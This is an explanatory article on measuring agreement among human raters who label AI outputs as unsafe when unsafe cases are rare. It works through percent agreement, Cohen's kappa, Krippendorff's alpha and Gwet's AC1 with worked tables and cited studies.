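# Measuring agreement among human overseers when unsafe behavior is rare

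## What do human overseers label, and what can their agreement show?

Companies that build AI systems pay people, called raters, to read what the systems produce and record whether it is unsafe. The judgment a rater records for one item, usually "unsafe" or "safe", is an oversight label. Because people differ on what counts as harmful, researchers commonly give the same items to two or more raters and measure how often their labels match. High agreement is the usual evidence that other people can rely on the labels.

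Agreement between reviewers is hard to interpret when unsafe items are rare. Suppose two reviewers label the same 1,000 chatbot outputs. Each flags 20 as unsafe, but only 10 outputs are flagged by both. The reviewers agree on 980 outputs, or 98%, even though each passed half of the outputs that the other flagged. Both considered 970 of those 980 outputs safe, so the 98% gives little information about the possibly unsafe outputs, which are the ones the company needed reviewers for.

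### Uses of oversight labels

Many oversight labels become training data. A reward model learns from human judgments to score outputs, and the developer then trains a chatbot to produce outputs that score highly. If raters approve a harmful kind of answer, the chatbot may learn to give it. Labels also train safety classifiers, which flag unsafe requests and replies so that an operator can block them. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset built at the chipmaker Nvidia for training such classifiers. Twelve annotators supplied 86,736 labels, at least three for each item, and agreed about 74% of the time. A majority vote decided whether each conversation counted as safe or unsafe.

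Those annotators judged whole conversations, so a rater could mark one unsafe because of the user's request, even where the model had refused to help. For conversations with an unsafe verdict, Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models decide whether the reply itself was harmful. Two raters who disagree about such a conversation may be judging different parts of it, so the instructions need to state whether the label applies to the request, the reply or the whole exchange.

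Better labels can improve a classifier, though the one measured gain here is modest. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a test in which researchers replaced only the labels in a public safety dataset, using new human ones. The classifier's mean F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe items that the classifier catches, rose from 0.800 to 0.811. The researchers had picked prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong, so these were borderline cases on which human raters also tend to differ.

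Labels also determine the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator judges successful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found this rate in 66 of them. Only 13 of the papers used human annotation, while 39 used automated classifiers and 35 used language models as judges. Even when scoring is automated, researchers need human labels to check how well it works.

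Human overseers also review live conversations, where their labels affect users most directly. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag ChatGPT accounts or conversations and trained staff then read the flagged activity in context. The reviewers decide whether it violates policy, suggests that the user may commit violence, needs closer investigation, or can be dismissed. Users who violate policy can lose their accounts, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals. Outsiders cannot tell how consistently the staff apply the criteria without the number of cases reviewed and some measure of how often a second reviewer would have decided differently.

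### How rare serious harm is in ordinary use

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implied signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warned that these figures might change materially as its definitions and methods improved. The figures count signs of distress in users, not failures by the model. Unsafe replies to these users should be rarer still, since the model handles some of the conversations properly.

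Other kinds of harm appear to be similarly uncommon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 1.5 million conversations for the potential for severe disempowerment, in which the AI's influence fundamentally compromises the user's judgment. The rate ranged from about one in 10,000 conversations to about one in 1,000, depending on the subject.

If 1 in 10,000 messages contains unsafe behavior, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no cases. Finding ten cases would require reading around 100,000 messages. Researchers therefore often give raters material selected for difficulty, and this selection affects the agreement figure. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which the company called fair reliability.

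The clinicians rated hard cases, so their lower agreement does not show that they are worse judges than the two reviewers who reached 98%. If the clinicians had rated a random sample of ordinary messages, their agreement would probably have been close to 100%, with no change in their judgment, because almost every message would have been harmless. Percent agreement depends on both the raters and the items, so comparing two percentages is meaningful only if we know how many unsafe items each set contained.

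### The two-by-two table

With two raters and two possible labels, every item falls into one of four cells. The table below gives the cells for the 1,000 outputs, with the letters statisticians commonly use for them.

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: unsafe** | a = 10 | b = 10 | 20 |
| **Rater A: safe** | c = 10 | d = 970 | 980 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

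Percent agreement is the share of items to which both raters give the same label. It equals (a + d) divided by the total, which here is 980 out of 1,000. A rater's flag rate is the share of items that the rater marks unsafe. It equals (a + b) divided by the total for Rater A and (a + c) divided by the total for Rater B, and both are 2%. This is 200 times OpenAI's estimate of how often messages show signs of psychosis or mania, so the example is a mild case of the problem.

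Prevalence is the share of items that are truly unsafe, and the table does not show it. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe items that a rater flags, and specificity is the share of truly safe items that a rater passes. Calculating either sensitivity or specificity requires a standard of truth from outside the table, such as the verdict of a specialist panel with more time and information than the raters had.

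Each row below uses a different assumption about which outputs in the example are unsafe, and all of these assumptions fit the same 1,000 pairs of labels.

| Outputs that are truly unsafe | Prevalence | Sensitivity of each rater | Specificity of each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 that both raters flagged | 1% | 100% | 99% |
| All 30 that at least one rater flagged | 3% | 67% | 100% |
| Those 30, and 10 more that both raters passed | 4% | 50% | 100% |

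Under the first assumption, the raters catch every unsafe output and are slightly overcautious, while under the last, each rater misses half of the unsafe outputs and both miss the same ten. The last assumption is plausible, because if 40 outputs were unsafe and each rater independently had an even chance of noticing each one, the expected cell counts would be exactly 10, 10, 10 and 970.

Wan and colleagues provide a real example, with an automated judge in place of the second rater. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 model responses to attacks and counted 48 as harmful. The HarmBench classifier, a tool built for scoring such attacks, agreed with the researcher on about 97% of the responses but missed 21 of the 48 harmful ones. Its sensitivity against the researcher's labels was therefore only 56%. Overall agreement was still high because its specificity was above 99% and most of the responses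 were safe.

Low prevalence also means that raters need very high specificity to keep false flags from outnumbering correct ones. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a rater with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity reviews a million messages, of which 100 are truly concerning, the rater would flag 99 of the concerning messages and 9,999 harmless ones. The rater would label 99% of all messages correctly, but fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct.

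### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which raters give the same label to the same item. Validity is the degree to which the labels capture the harm that the researchers set out to measure. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, but it does not guarantee validity. If an item has a single correct label and two raters disagree about it, at least one of them must be wrong. The 20 disagreements in the example therefore mean that at least 20 labels are wrong, and both raters could also be wrong on any of the 980 items where they agree.

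Raters can easily agree on a wrong label. Suppose a chatbot, asked for disinformation, invents a historical event in a country that neither rater knows well. Wan and colleagues noticed in their own labelling that an annotator may be unable to tell whether such a claim is false and may accept a fabrication as plausible. If both raters take the invented event for real history, they both mark the output safe, which adds to cell d and raises their percent agreement. Adding a third rater with the same gap in knowledge would make the label seem more reliable without making it more accurate.

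Some evidence suggests that raters make systematic mistakes. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares the majority label of three human annotators with the majority label of three language models that had read a detailed written definition of each category. The two majorities differed on 91 cases, and in these the researchers found two systematic errors by the annotators. Random slips tend to lower agreement, because two people seldom make the same slip on the same item, but a systematic error can leave agreement unchanged or raise it.

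Validity also requires stating what the raters were supposed to detect. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether a model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm. A model that writes an absurd fake news story on request has complied, but the story is probably harmless because no reader would believe it. Raters who all judge compliance will agree that the attack succeeded, and they will all be wrong if the study is about real-world danger. Of the 76 papers in the review, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness, so their readers have no stated standard for checking a label, however many raters agreed on it.

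### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement has a serious defect even as a measure of reliability alone. A third rater who marked all 1,000 outputs safe without opening any of them would agree with Rater A on 980. Rater B also agrees with Rater A on 980, despite having read the outputs and found ten of the same problems.

Statisticians deal with this by asking how much agreement would have occurred without any shared judgment, and then measuring how far the raters did better. The quantity they subtract is chance agreement. Most of the coefficients that researchers report have the same form:

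coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. The result is 1 when the raters agree on every item, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

The two reviewers' observed agreement is 0.98 whichever coefficient a researcher uses. Chance agreement can't be observed, so the researcher has to estimate it by assuming how raters would behave if they had no common idea of harm. Several assumptions are defensible, and the resulting coefficients can differ sharply on the same labels. This happened in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), where three experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels but scored 0.067 on Cohen's kappa, the best-known coefficient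 of this form.

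## Why do kappa and alpha fall when harmful cases are rare?

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960. To estimate chance agreement, Cohen supposed that each rater hands out labels at random but keeps to their own flag rate. In the 1,000-output example, both reviewers flag 2%. Two people who each flagged a random 2% would both flag a given output 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time and both pass it 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of the time. They would agree on 96.08% of the outputs without reading any of them, so

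kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0192 / 0.0392 = 0.49

The correction does account for a rater who passes everything without reading it, because chance agreement with Rater A then equals observed agreement, making kappa 0.

### The kappa family

Scott's pi is one of three other coefficients that, like Cohen's kappa, estimate chance agreement from how often raters use each label. It dates from 1955, before kappa, and differs from it in one step. As Gwet (2002) explains in *Kappa Statistic is not Satisfactory for Assessing the Extent of Agreement*, Scott averaged the two raters' flag rates before calculating chance agreement, while Cohen kept them separate, objecting that an average hides any difference in how the raters work. The results are usually close, and they are identical when both raters flag equally often.

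Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more than two raters. Observed agreement on an item is the share of rater pairs who gave it the same label (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*). If two of three raters flag an output, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores one third. Fleiss averaged these scores over all items and calculated chance agreement from the pooled flag rate.

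Klaus Krippendorff developed Krippendorff's alpha for analyzing texts. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. With two raters, two labels and no missing ratings, it equals Scott's pi plus a tiny correction for sample size. Its advantage is that it also works when raters skip some items, which is normal in a large labelling project, and on ordered scales, where a researcher can count "safe" against "dangerous" as a bigger disagreement than "safe" against "borderline".

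| Coefficient | Flag rates behind chance agreement | Raters | Missing labels | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own | Two | No | Only in a weighted version |
| Scott's pi | Pooled | Two | No | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Pooled | Two or more, the same number for each item | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled | Two or more | Yes | Yes |

All four coefficients are 0.49 on the 1,000 outputs, so switching from one to another does little to prevent the drop when harmful cases are rare. What follows about kappa also applies to alpha.

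### The cost of one disagreement

Suppose both raters have the same flag rate p and disagree on a share d of the items. Observed agreement is 1 − d. Chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p(1 − p). Putting both into the general formula gives

kappa = 1 − d / (2p(1 − p))

The term 2p(1 − p) is how often the raters would disagree if they labelled at random. It is 0.5 when raters flag half of the items and shrinks towards zero as flags become rare. As it shrinks, the same number of disagreements lowers kappa more. In each row below, two raters label 1,000 outputs and disagree on exactly 20.

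| Flag rate | Outputs each rater flags | Outputs both flag | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 490 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 98% | 0.89 |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 98% | 0.79 |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 98% | −0.01 |

In the last row, the raters have no flags in common but still agree on 98% of the outputs. When flags are rare, kappa is close to the proportion of one rater's flags that the other rater also made.

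The formula also helps explain why the three experts who agreed on 92.6% of their labels had a kappa of only 0.067. If 92.6% is typical for any two of them and they used the rarer label equally often, each must have used it on only about 4% of the items. Two people who each use a label on 4% of items can disagree on at most about 8%. These experts disagreed on 7.4%, so they must almost never have chosen the rarer label for the same item.

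### The two paradoxes

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two ways in which kappa seemed misleading. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) works through examples of both. The tables here treat the rarer label in each set as "unsafe", which doesn't change kappa.

One paradox is high agreement with low kappa. Two pairs of raters each label 100 items, and each pair agrees on 85:

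| | Labels evenly split | One label rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters: unsafe | 40 | 5 |
| Only Rater A: unsafe | 9 | 5 |
| Only Rater B: unsafe | 6 | 10 |
| Both raters: safe | 45 | 80 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 78% |
| **Kappa** | **0.70** | **0.32** |

The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* uses a set of 60 eyes that examiners had marked "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), 52 of them "yes", but kappa was 0.18. Artificially splitting the agreed cases into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", without changing the seven disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77.

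The other paradox is that kappa can rise when raters' flag rates move apart. Both pairs of raters below agree on the same number of unsafe and safe items. They differ only in which rater flagged the items they disagreed on.

| | Equal flag rates | Different flag rates |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters: unsafe | 20 | 20 |
| Only Rater A: unsafe | 20 | 5 |
| Only Rater B: unsafe | 20 | 35 |
| Both raters: safe | 40 | 40 |
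| Flag rates of A and B | 40% and 40% | 25% and 55% |
| Percent agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Chance agreement | 52% | 47.5% |
| **Kappa** | **0.17** | **0.24** |

Raters who flag at different rates would agree less often by chance, so the same 60% agreement gives them a higher kappa. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (Warrens, 2010) proves the general result that, at a fixed level of agreement, Cohen's kappa is lower for raters whose flag rates are similar. Scott's pi is 0.17 for both pairs because both have an average flag rate of 40%. This is a reason to prefer pi or alpha when any rater on a labelling team might receive any item, since one rater's extra strictness is then a fault in the labels.

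When harm is rare, though, this second effect can be tiny, and kappa and alpha fall almost entirely because the flag rate is low. If Rater A had flagged 30 outputs in the 1,000-output example and Rater B only 10, all of them among A's 30, the raters would still disagree on 20, and kappa would rise from 0.490 to 0.492.

### Equally accurate raters, falling kappa

The examples so far hold agreement fixed. A fairer test holds the raters fixed and changes only what they read. Take two raters who each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and who make their mistakes independently of each other. Each rater's flag rate is

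p = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

and the share of items that both flag is

prevalence × sensitivity² + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)²

With equal flag rates, kappa equals the share that both flag minus p², divided by p(1 − p). The subtraction simplifies, and the result is

kappa = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (p(1 − p))

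Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, derived this formula. It covers Scott's pi too: Blackman and Koval (1993) showed that under Kraemer's model pi and kappa are equivalent in large samples. For the two raters it gives these values:

| Prevalence | Flag rate | Percent agreement | Share of flags that are correct | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
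| 50% | 41% | 82.0% | 98% | 0.63 |
| 10% | 9.8% | 93.3% | 82% | 0.62 |
| 1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 29% | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96.1% | 4% | 0.03 |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 96.1% | 0.4% | 0.003 |

Percent agreement rises down the table while kappa eventually falls sharply, even though the raters judge items the same way throughout. As the share of unsafe items drops from 50%, kappa for these raters first rises, peaking at 0.68 when about a quarter of the items are unsafe. It falls steeply only once unsafe items are so rare that false flags are about as common as correct ones.

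At a prevalence of 0.1%, 100,000 outputs contain 100 unsafe ones. Each rater flags 80 of the unsafe outputs and 1,998 harmless ones. Because the false flags are independent, the raters mostly flag different harmless outputs, and only 104 outputs get two flags. If each rater had flagged the same number of outputs at random, about 43 would have gotten two flags.

### Does the fall deserve the name "paradox"?

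Kraemer thought a low kappa could be accurate. On this view, kappa measures how well a label separates the items of a particular population, and it can be low because the raters are careless or because the items hardly differ. Kraemer's example is a diagnosis with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity for a condition that affects 5% of patients. Its kappa is 0.448, although few medical tests of the time were more accurate. Better training would not help much in that case, but more subjects or several independent judgments of each one would. Under a standard formula, averaging three measurements raises a reliability of 0.40 to 0.67, and averaging five raises it to 0.77.

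Kraemer also showed that, for a single label, kappa is the probability that another rater would flag an item the first rater flagged, minus the probability that another rater would flag an item the first rater passed. In the 1,000-output example, Rater B flags 10 of the 20 outputs that A flagged and 10 of the 980 that A passed. The difference is 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49. For the pair reading outputs at 0.1% prevalence, the two probabilities are 5% and 2%, so knowing that one rater flagged an output helps only slightly in predicting what the other will do.

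Werner Vach defended kappa along similar lines in 2005, and Vach and Gerke (2023) repeat in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa* that any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence as well as on agreement. If two raters each give the common label to 90% of items, they can disagree on at most 20%, so their agreement cannot fall below 80%. Similarly, the two reviewers, with flag rates of 2%, had to agree on at least 96% of the outputs, so their 98% agreement is halfway between the minimum and 100%.

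Labels at low prevalence have a real weakness, and kappa reflects it. At 0.1% prevalence, a company that acted on every flag from the raters would be wrong 96 times in 100. The kappa of 0.03 therefore shouldn't be dismissed as an artefact in favour of the 96% agreement.

One example that critics use against kappa supports kappa better than it supports their criticism. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), Zec, Soriani and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomized individuals or whole communities. The evaluators agreed on 48 trials, or 84%, but kappa was 0.04, and Zec and colleagues concluded that kappa was misleading. However, one evaluator never used the "community" label, and the other two used it four and six times. Since all three never agreed on that label, the ten uses must have fallen on the nine disputed trials, and just one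 trial got the label twice. Someone looking for the community trials could not have relied on these evaluators.

Gwet argues that the chance term is wrong. Someone who labels at random agrees with another rater half of the time, so in Gwet's view chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, and it is hard to imagine raters nearly always agreeing by luck. In the 1,000-output example, Cohen's method puts chance agreement at 96%, as if the reviewers had been guessing throughout. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* makes the related complaint that kappa gives no credit for expertise, since raters may pass most items because they can see that most are harmless. This describes conscientious raters fairly, but in safety work two bored reviewers who pass everything will also agree nearly always, without any shared judgment. The next section covers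 AC1, the coefficient Gwet proposes as a remedy.

Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, raise a different objection that is harder to answer. They accept kappa as a measure of reliability and think that much of its odd behavior makes sense when it is read that way. They still advise against using it when one class is rare, because it then reflects prevalence more than the quality of the judgments. For raters with 95% sensitivity and specificity at 1% prevalence, kappa is 0.14. Raising prevalence by one percentage point would add about 0.12, while the same increase would add about 0.026 for specificity and only 0.003 for sensitivity.

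When unsafe outputs are rare, kappa depends far more on false flags than on missed harm, though missed harm is often the main worry in safety work. At 0.1% prevalence, the two raters disagree on about 3,950 of 100,000 outputs, and only 32 of those are unsafe, so their kappa of 0.03 almost entirely reflects false flags. Kappa would rise to 0.05 if both raters caught every unsafe output and drop to 0.01 if they missed 60% of them. Raising their specificity from 98% to 99.9%, with sensitivity unchanged, would lift it to 0.36.

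Small samples also make kappa unstable. Erdmann and colleagues cite a case with 100 subjects in which two raters agree on the only positive case, and kappa falls from 1.0 to 0.66 if one of them flags a second. In their simulations with 200 subjects, two raters, 1% prevalence, 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the standard error of kappa was 0.22, so a single estimate could be far from the true value. Even the 0.49 from 1,000 outputs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, because it depends on 30 flagged outputs.

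Kraemer's formula also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, and Erdmann and colleagues note that this often fails in practice. Suppose an alarming but innocent phrase leads both raters to flag the same 1,998 harmless outputs. Kappa would then be close to 1, even though only 4% of the flags would be correct. A low kappa at low prevalence is good evidence that single labels are untrustworthy, but a high kappa is much weaker evidence that they are right.

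Kappa therefore helps show how far to trust one person's label on one stream of outputs. It cannot show whether one team judges better than another unless both read material with a similar share of unsafe items, and it barely measures whether raters catch the harm that is present.

### Why fixed cut-offs do not work

Researchers often interpret kappa using a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 count as "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 as "fair", up to 0.60 as "moderate", up to 0.80 as "substantial", and above that as "almost perfect". Landis and Koch recommended the scale as a useful guide but acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out. The scale is a poor guide when harmful cases are rare, because the label depends heavily on prevalence. The raters with 0.80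 sensitivity and 0.98 specificity have "substantial" agreement at 50% prevalence, "fair" agreement at 1% and "slight" agreement at 0.1%.

The scale can also make raters look better than they are. Two raters with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity reach a kappa of 0.81, or "almost perfect", on a set split evenly between safe and unsafe outputs. In ordinary traffic where 1% of outputs are unsafe, only 16% of the outputs each rater flagged would be unsafe.

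Krippendorff sets stricter cut-offs for alpha, advising researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when it lies between 0.67 and 0.80. By Kraemer's formula, even if both raters catch every unsafe output, reaching 0.80 requires each rater's false-flag rate to be no more than about a quarter of the prevalence. That allows one false flag per 400 safe outputs at 1% prevalence, and one per 4,000 at 0.1%. The 0.67 cut-off allows about twice as many, or one per 2,000 at 0.1% prevalence. Very careful raters could miss that target when harm is rare, while raters whose false alarms would overwhelm a live system could meet it on a test set split evenly between safe and unsafe outputs.

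A company can set a sounder target by deciding what sensitivity and specificity it would accept from raters, estimating how common unsafe outputs are in the population being rated, and calculating the kappa such raters would reach. If it would accept a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and about 1% of its outputs are unsafe, it should expect a kappa of 0.22, and a result near that would not be a reason to retrain the raters. The comparison makes sense only if the test items resemble the ones the raters will later face, which is why Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, advised running reliability studies where the condition is about as common as in the intended use.

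## Do Gwet's AC1 and similar coefficients solve the problem?

Kappa's chance term treats every label as a possible guess. Kilem Gwet's AC1 instead assumes that raters know the right label for most items and guess only on the rest. Vach and Gerke counted 160 citations of Gwet's main paper on AC1 in 2021, up from 3 in 2010. On the 1,000 outputs where kappa is 0.49, AC1 is 0.979. AC1 avoids kappa's fall because it stays close to percent agreement, but for the same reason it barely depends on whether two raters flag the same outputs.

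### How AC1 estimates chance agreement

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) assumes that a rater either knows an item's true label and records it or flips a fair coin. Two raters agree by chance only if at least one of them flipped a coin, so chance agreement is the share of items that involved a coin flip multiplied by how often the raters agree on those items.

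They agree on half of them, because a fair coin matches any other label half of the time. The share of items with a coin flip is harder to find, since the labels do not reveal who guessed. Gwet infers it from the flag rate. If unsafe outputs are rare, raters who know the right labels flag few outputs, while raters who flip coins flag half of them, so a flag rate near 50% suggests a lot of guessing. Gwet measures this with the variance of the label, p(1 − p), where p is the two raters' average flag rate. The variance peaks at 1/4, when p is 0.5, and dividing by that maximum gives a scale from 0 to 1:

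share of items with a coin flip ≈ p(1 − p) / (1/4) = 4p(1 − p)

chance agreement = 1/2 × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

This chance term can never exceed 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as flags become rare. With both reviewers flagging 2% of the outputs, the formula puts coin flips at 7.84% of outputs and chance agreement at 3.92%, compared with 96.08% under Cohen's method. The result is

AC1 = (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) = 0.979

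AC1 uses the flag rate to estimate how often raters guess. Gwet acknowledges that this is an approximation, and it suits safety work badly. A reviewer who is unsure or bored may pass the output, which lowers the flag rate and makes the labels look more certain. The rater who marked all 1,000 outputs safe without opening any gets an AC1 of 0.980 with Rater A, slightly above Rater B's 0.979.

### S and AC2

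S is older and simpler. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed it in 1954, assuming that raters without shared judgment would spread their labels evenly over the categories. Chance agreement is then 1 divided by the number of categories. With two labels it is always 0.5, so S is twice the percent agreement minus one, or 0.96 for the two reviewers. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin's 1993 method gives the same number. They replaced the two agreement cells of the table with their average, did the same for the two disagreement cells, and calculated kappa from the new table. They called this prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. In *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024), Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues repeat the common criticism that S only rescales percent agreement and corrects for nothing, which is true with two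 labels.

S depends on how many categories the researcher lists. Raters who agree on 80% of items score 0.60 if the form offers two categories and 0.77 if it offers eight, even if they never use the other six. AC1 has a similar weakness, which matters for safety forms with long lists of harms. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives an example in which three annotators checked four news sentences for 31 types of bias and never used 20 of them. When each type was treated as a separate yes-or-no decision, AC1 was 0.90 and S was 0.83. Without the unused types, AC1 fell to 0.65 and S to 0.52, while a pooled version of kappa stayed at 0.23.

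AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scales, such as severity ratings, by giving partial credit for near misses. *PrivDev* (2026), a paper on classifying types of data in software, uses weights that fall with the square of the distance between two labels. On a four-point scale, labels one step apart get 0.89 of full credit, labels two steps apart get 0.56, and labels at opposite ends get none. AC2 can differ from alpha as much as AC1 does from kappa. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, raters scored the language and clarity of hospital documents, and the same scores gave an AC2 of 0.88 and an alpha of 0.02. The paper attributes part of the gap to scores clustering at the top of the scale, but also warns that the ratings may barely distinguish one document from another.

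### AC1 without shared flags

Each rater in the table below flags 20 of 1,000 outputs. Only the overlap between their flags changes.

| | Outputs both flag | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the flags shared | 10 | 98% | 0.49 | 0.979 | 0.96 |
| Raters flag independently | 0.4 on average | 96.08% | 0 | 0.959 | 0.92 |
| No flags shared | 0 | 96% | −0.02 | 0.958 | 0.92 |

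Two people who each flagged 20 outputs at random would score an AC1 of 0.959. At these flag rates, AC1 can only range from 0.958, when they flag none of the same outputs, to 1, when they flag exactly the same ones.

Menzner and Leidner recommend reporting the lowest value a coefficient could take given the observed flag rates. In their news example, the AC1 of 0.90 had a minimum of 0.83, so it was much less impressive than it looked. They also show that zero means something different on each coefficient. In their simulations, annotators who applied each label to a random 20% of items had a pooled kappa of about 0, an S of 0.36 and an AC1 of 0.53. An AC1 of zero would require far more disagreement, such as two raters each flipping a coin for every item.

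The better baseline depends on how people fail at the task. Someone forced to choose between two equally likely diagnoses might guess as if flipping a coin, but kappa's baseline is more realistic for bored safety reviewers who pass nearly everything.

The narrow range also makes AC1 vary less from sample to sample than kappa. Menzner and Leidner report that Konstantinidis, Le and Gao recommended AC1 partly for this reason. For the 1,000 outputs, Gwet's variance formula gives AC1 a 95% confidence interval of about 0.970 to 0.988, while kappa's is roughly 0.3 to 0.7. But random flagging gives 0.959 on AC1 and 0 on kappa, so AC1 is no more precise relative to the gap between the reviewers' score and the score from random flagging.

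### Vach and Gerke's objections

Vach and Gerke point out that 2p(1 − p), which Gwet calls chance agreement, is the rate at which two independent raters with flag rate p would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. AC1 also reverses the effect of rarity, rising as the flag rate moves away from 50% when the level of agreement is fixed. The next table adds AC1 for the earlier pairs of raters who disagree on exactly 20 of 1,000 outputs.

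| Flag rate | Outputs both flag | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 of each rater's 500 | 0.96 | 0.960 |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.976 |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 0.79 | 0.978 |
| 2% | 10 of 20 | 0.49 | 0.979 |
| 1% | 0 of 10 | −0.01 | 0.980 |

AC1 is highest for the pair with no flags in common.

In one of Vach and Gerke's examples, two raters each call 90% of items positive and agree on only 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.76 would count as "substantial" agreement, but Vach and Gerke reject using that scale for AC1, as does the review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. Vach and Gerke say researchers are under pressure to switch to AC1 while keeping the scale, and they describe this pressure as an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary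 assessment rules".

AC1 can be high even when there is little evidence that raters agree on the rare cases. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a case study that Gwet co-authored and that helped to popularize AC1, pairs of clinicians in Thailand diagnosed personality disorders. In four of the comparisons, one clinician diagnosed a disorder in a single patient and the other diagnosed it in nobody. Kappa was 0 in all four, and AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. Wongpakaran et al. counted these results in favor of AC1 because it was close to the percent agreement. But the clinicians had not agreed on a single case of the disorder, and eight or ten patients per pair were too few to show much about whether they would.

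Gwet's own illustration has the same problem. Two raters classify 125 people and agree that 118 belong in the common category. One rater puts two people in the rare category, and the other puts five different people there. Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers hard to justify when the raters agree on 94.4% of people. AC1 is 0.94. If the raters were reviewing outputs and the rare category were "unsafe", seven outputs would be flagged, each by only one rater.

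AC1 also depends on prevalence. For the two raters from the previous section, who each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, AC1 is 0.65 when half of the outputs are unsafe, 0.92 at a prevalence of 10% and 0.96 at 0.1%. Over the same range, the share of their flags that are correct drops from 98% to 4%. If both raters missed every unsafe output at 0.1% prevalence, their AC1 would rise slightly, from 0.9588 to 0.9592, because they would agree on all the outputs they missed.

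### The claim that AC1 is less biased

Gwet tested the coefficients in a simulation. In each run, two simulated raters classified 20 to 100 people, about 95% of whom had the trait being rated. Each rater guessed at a set rate and was otherwise always right. Gwet defined true reliability as how often the raters agreed on the cases that remained after chance agreements were removed. AC1 came within about 2% of true reliability on average, while kappa and pi fell short by 32% to 63%.

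Vach and Gerke reply that the target comes from the same coin-flip model as AC1, so it is no surprise that AC1 lands closest to it. A short calculation supports them. In Gwet's model, raters disagree only when someone flips a coin, and coin flips produce agreement as often as disagreement. The number of chance agreements must therefore equal the number of disagreements on average, which makes the true reliability

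(2 × percent agreement − 1) / percent agreement

For the two reviewers, this is 0.96 / 0.98 = 0.980. The target depends only on percent agreement, so it doesn't reflect whether the raters flagged any of the same items. Kappa doesn't match the target because it measures a different quantity.

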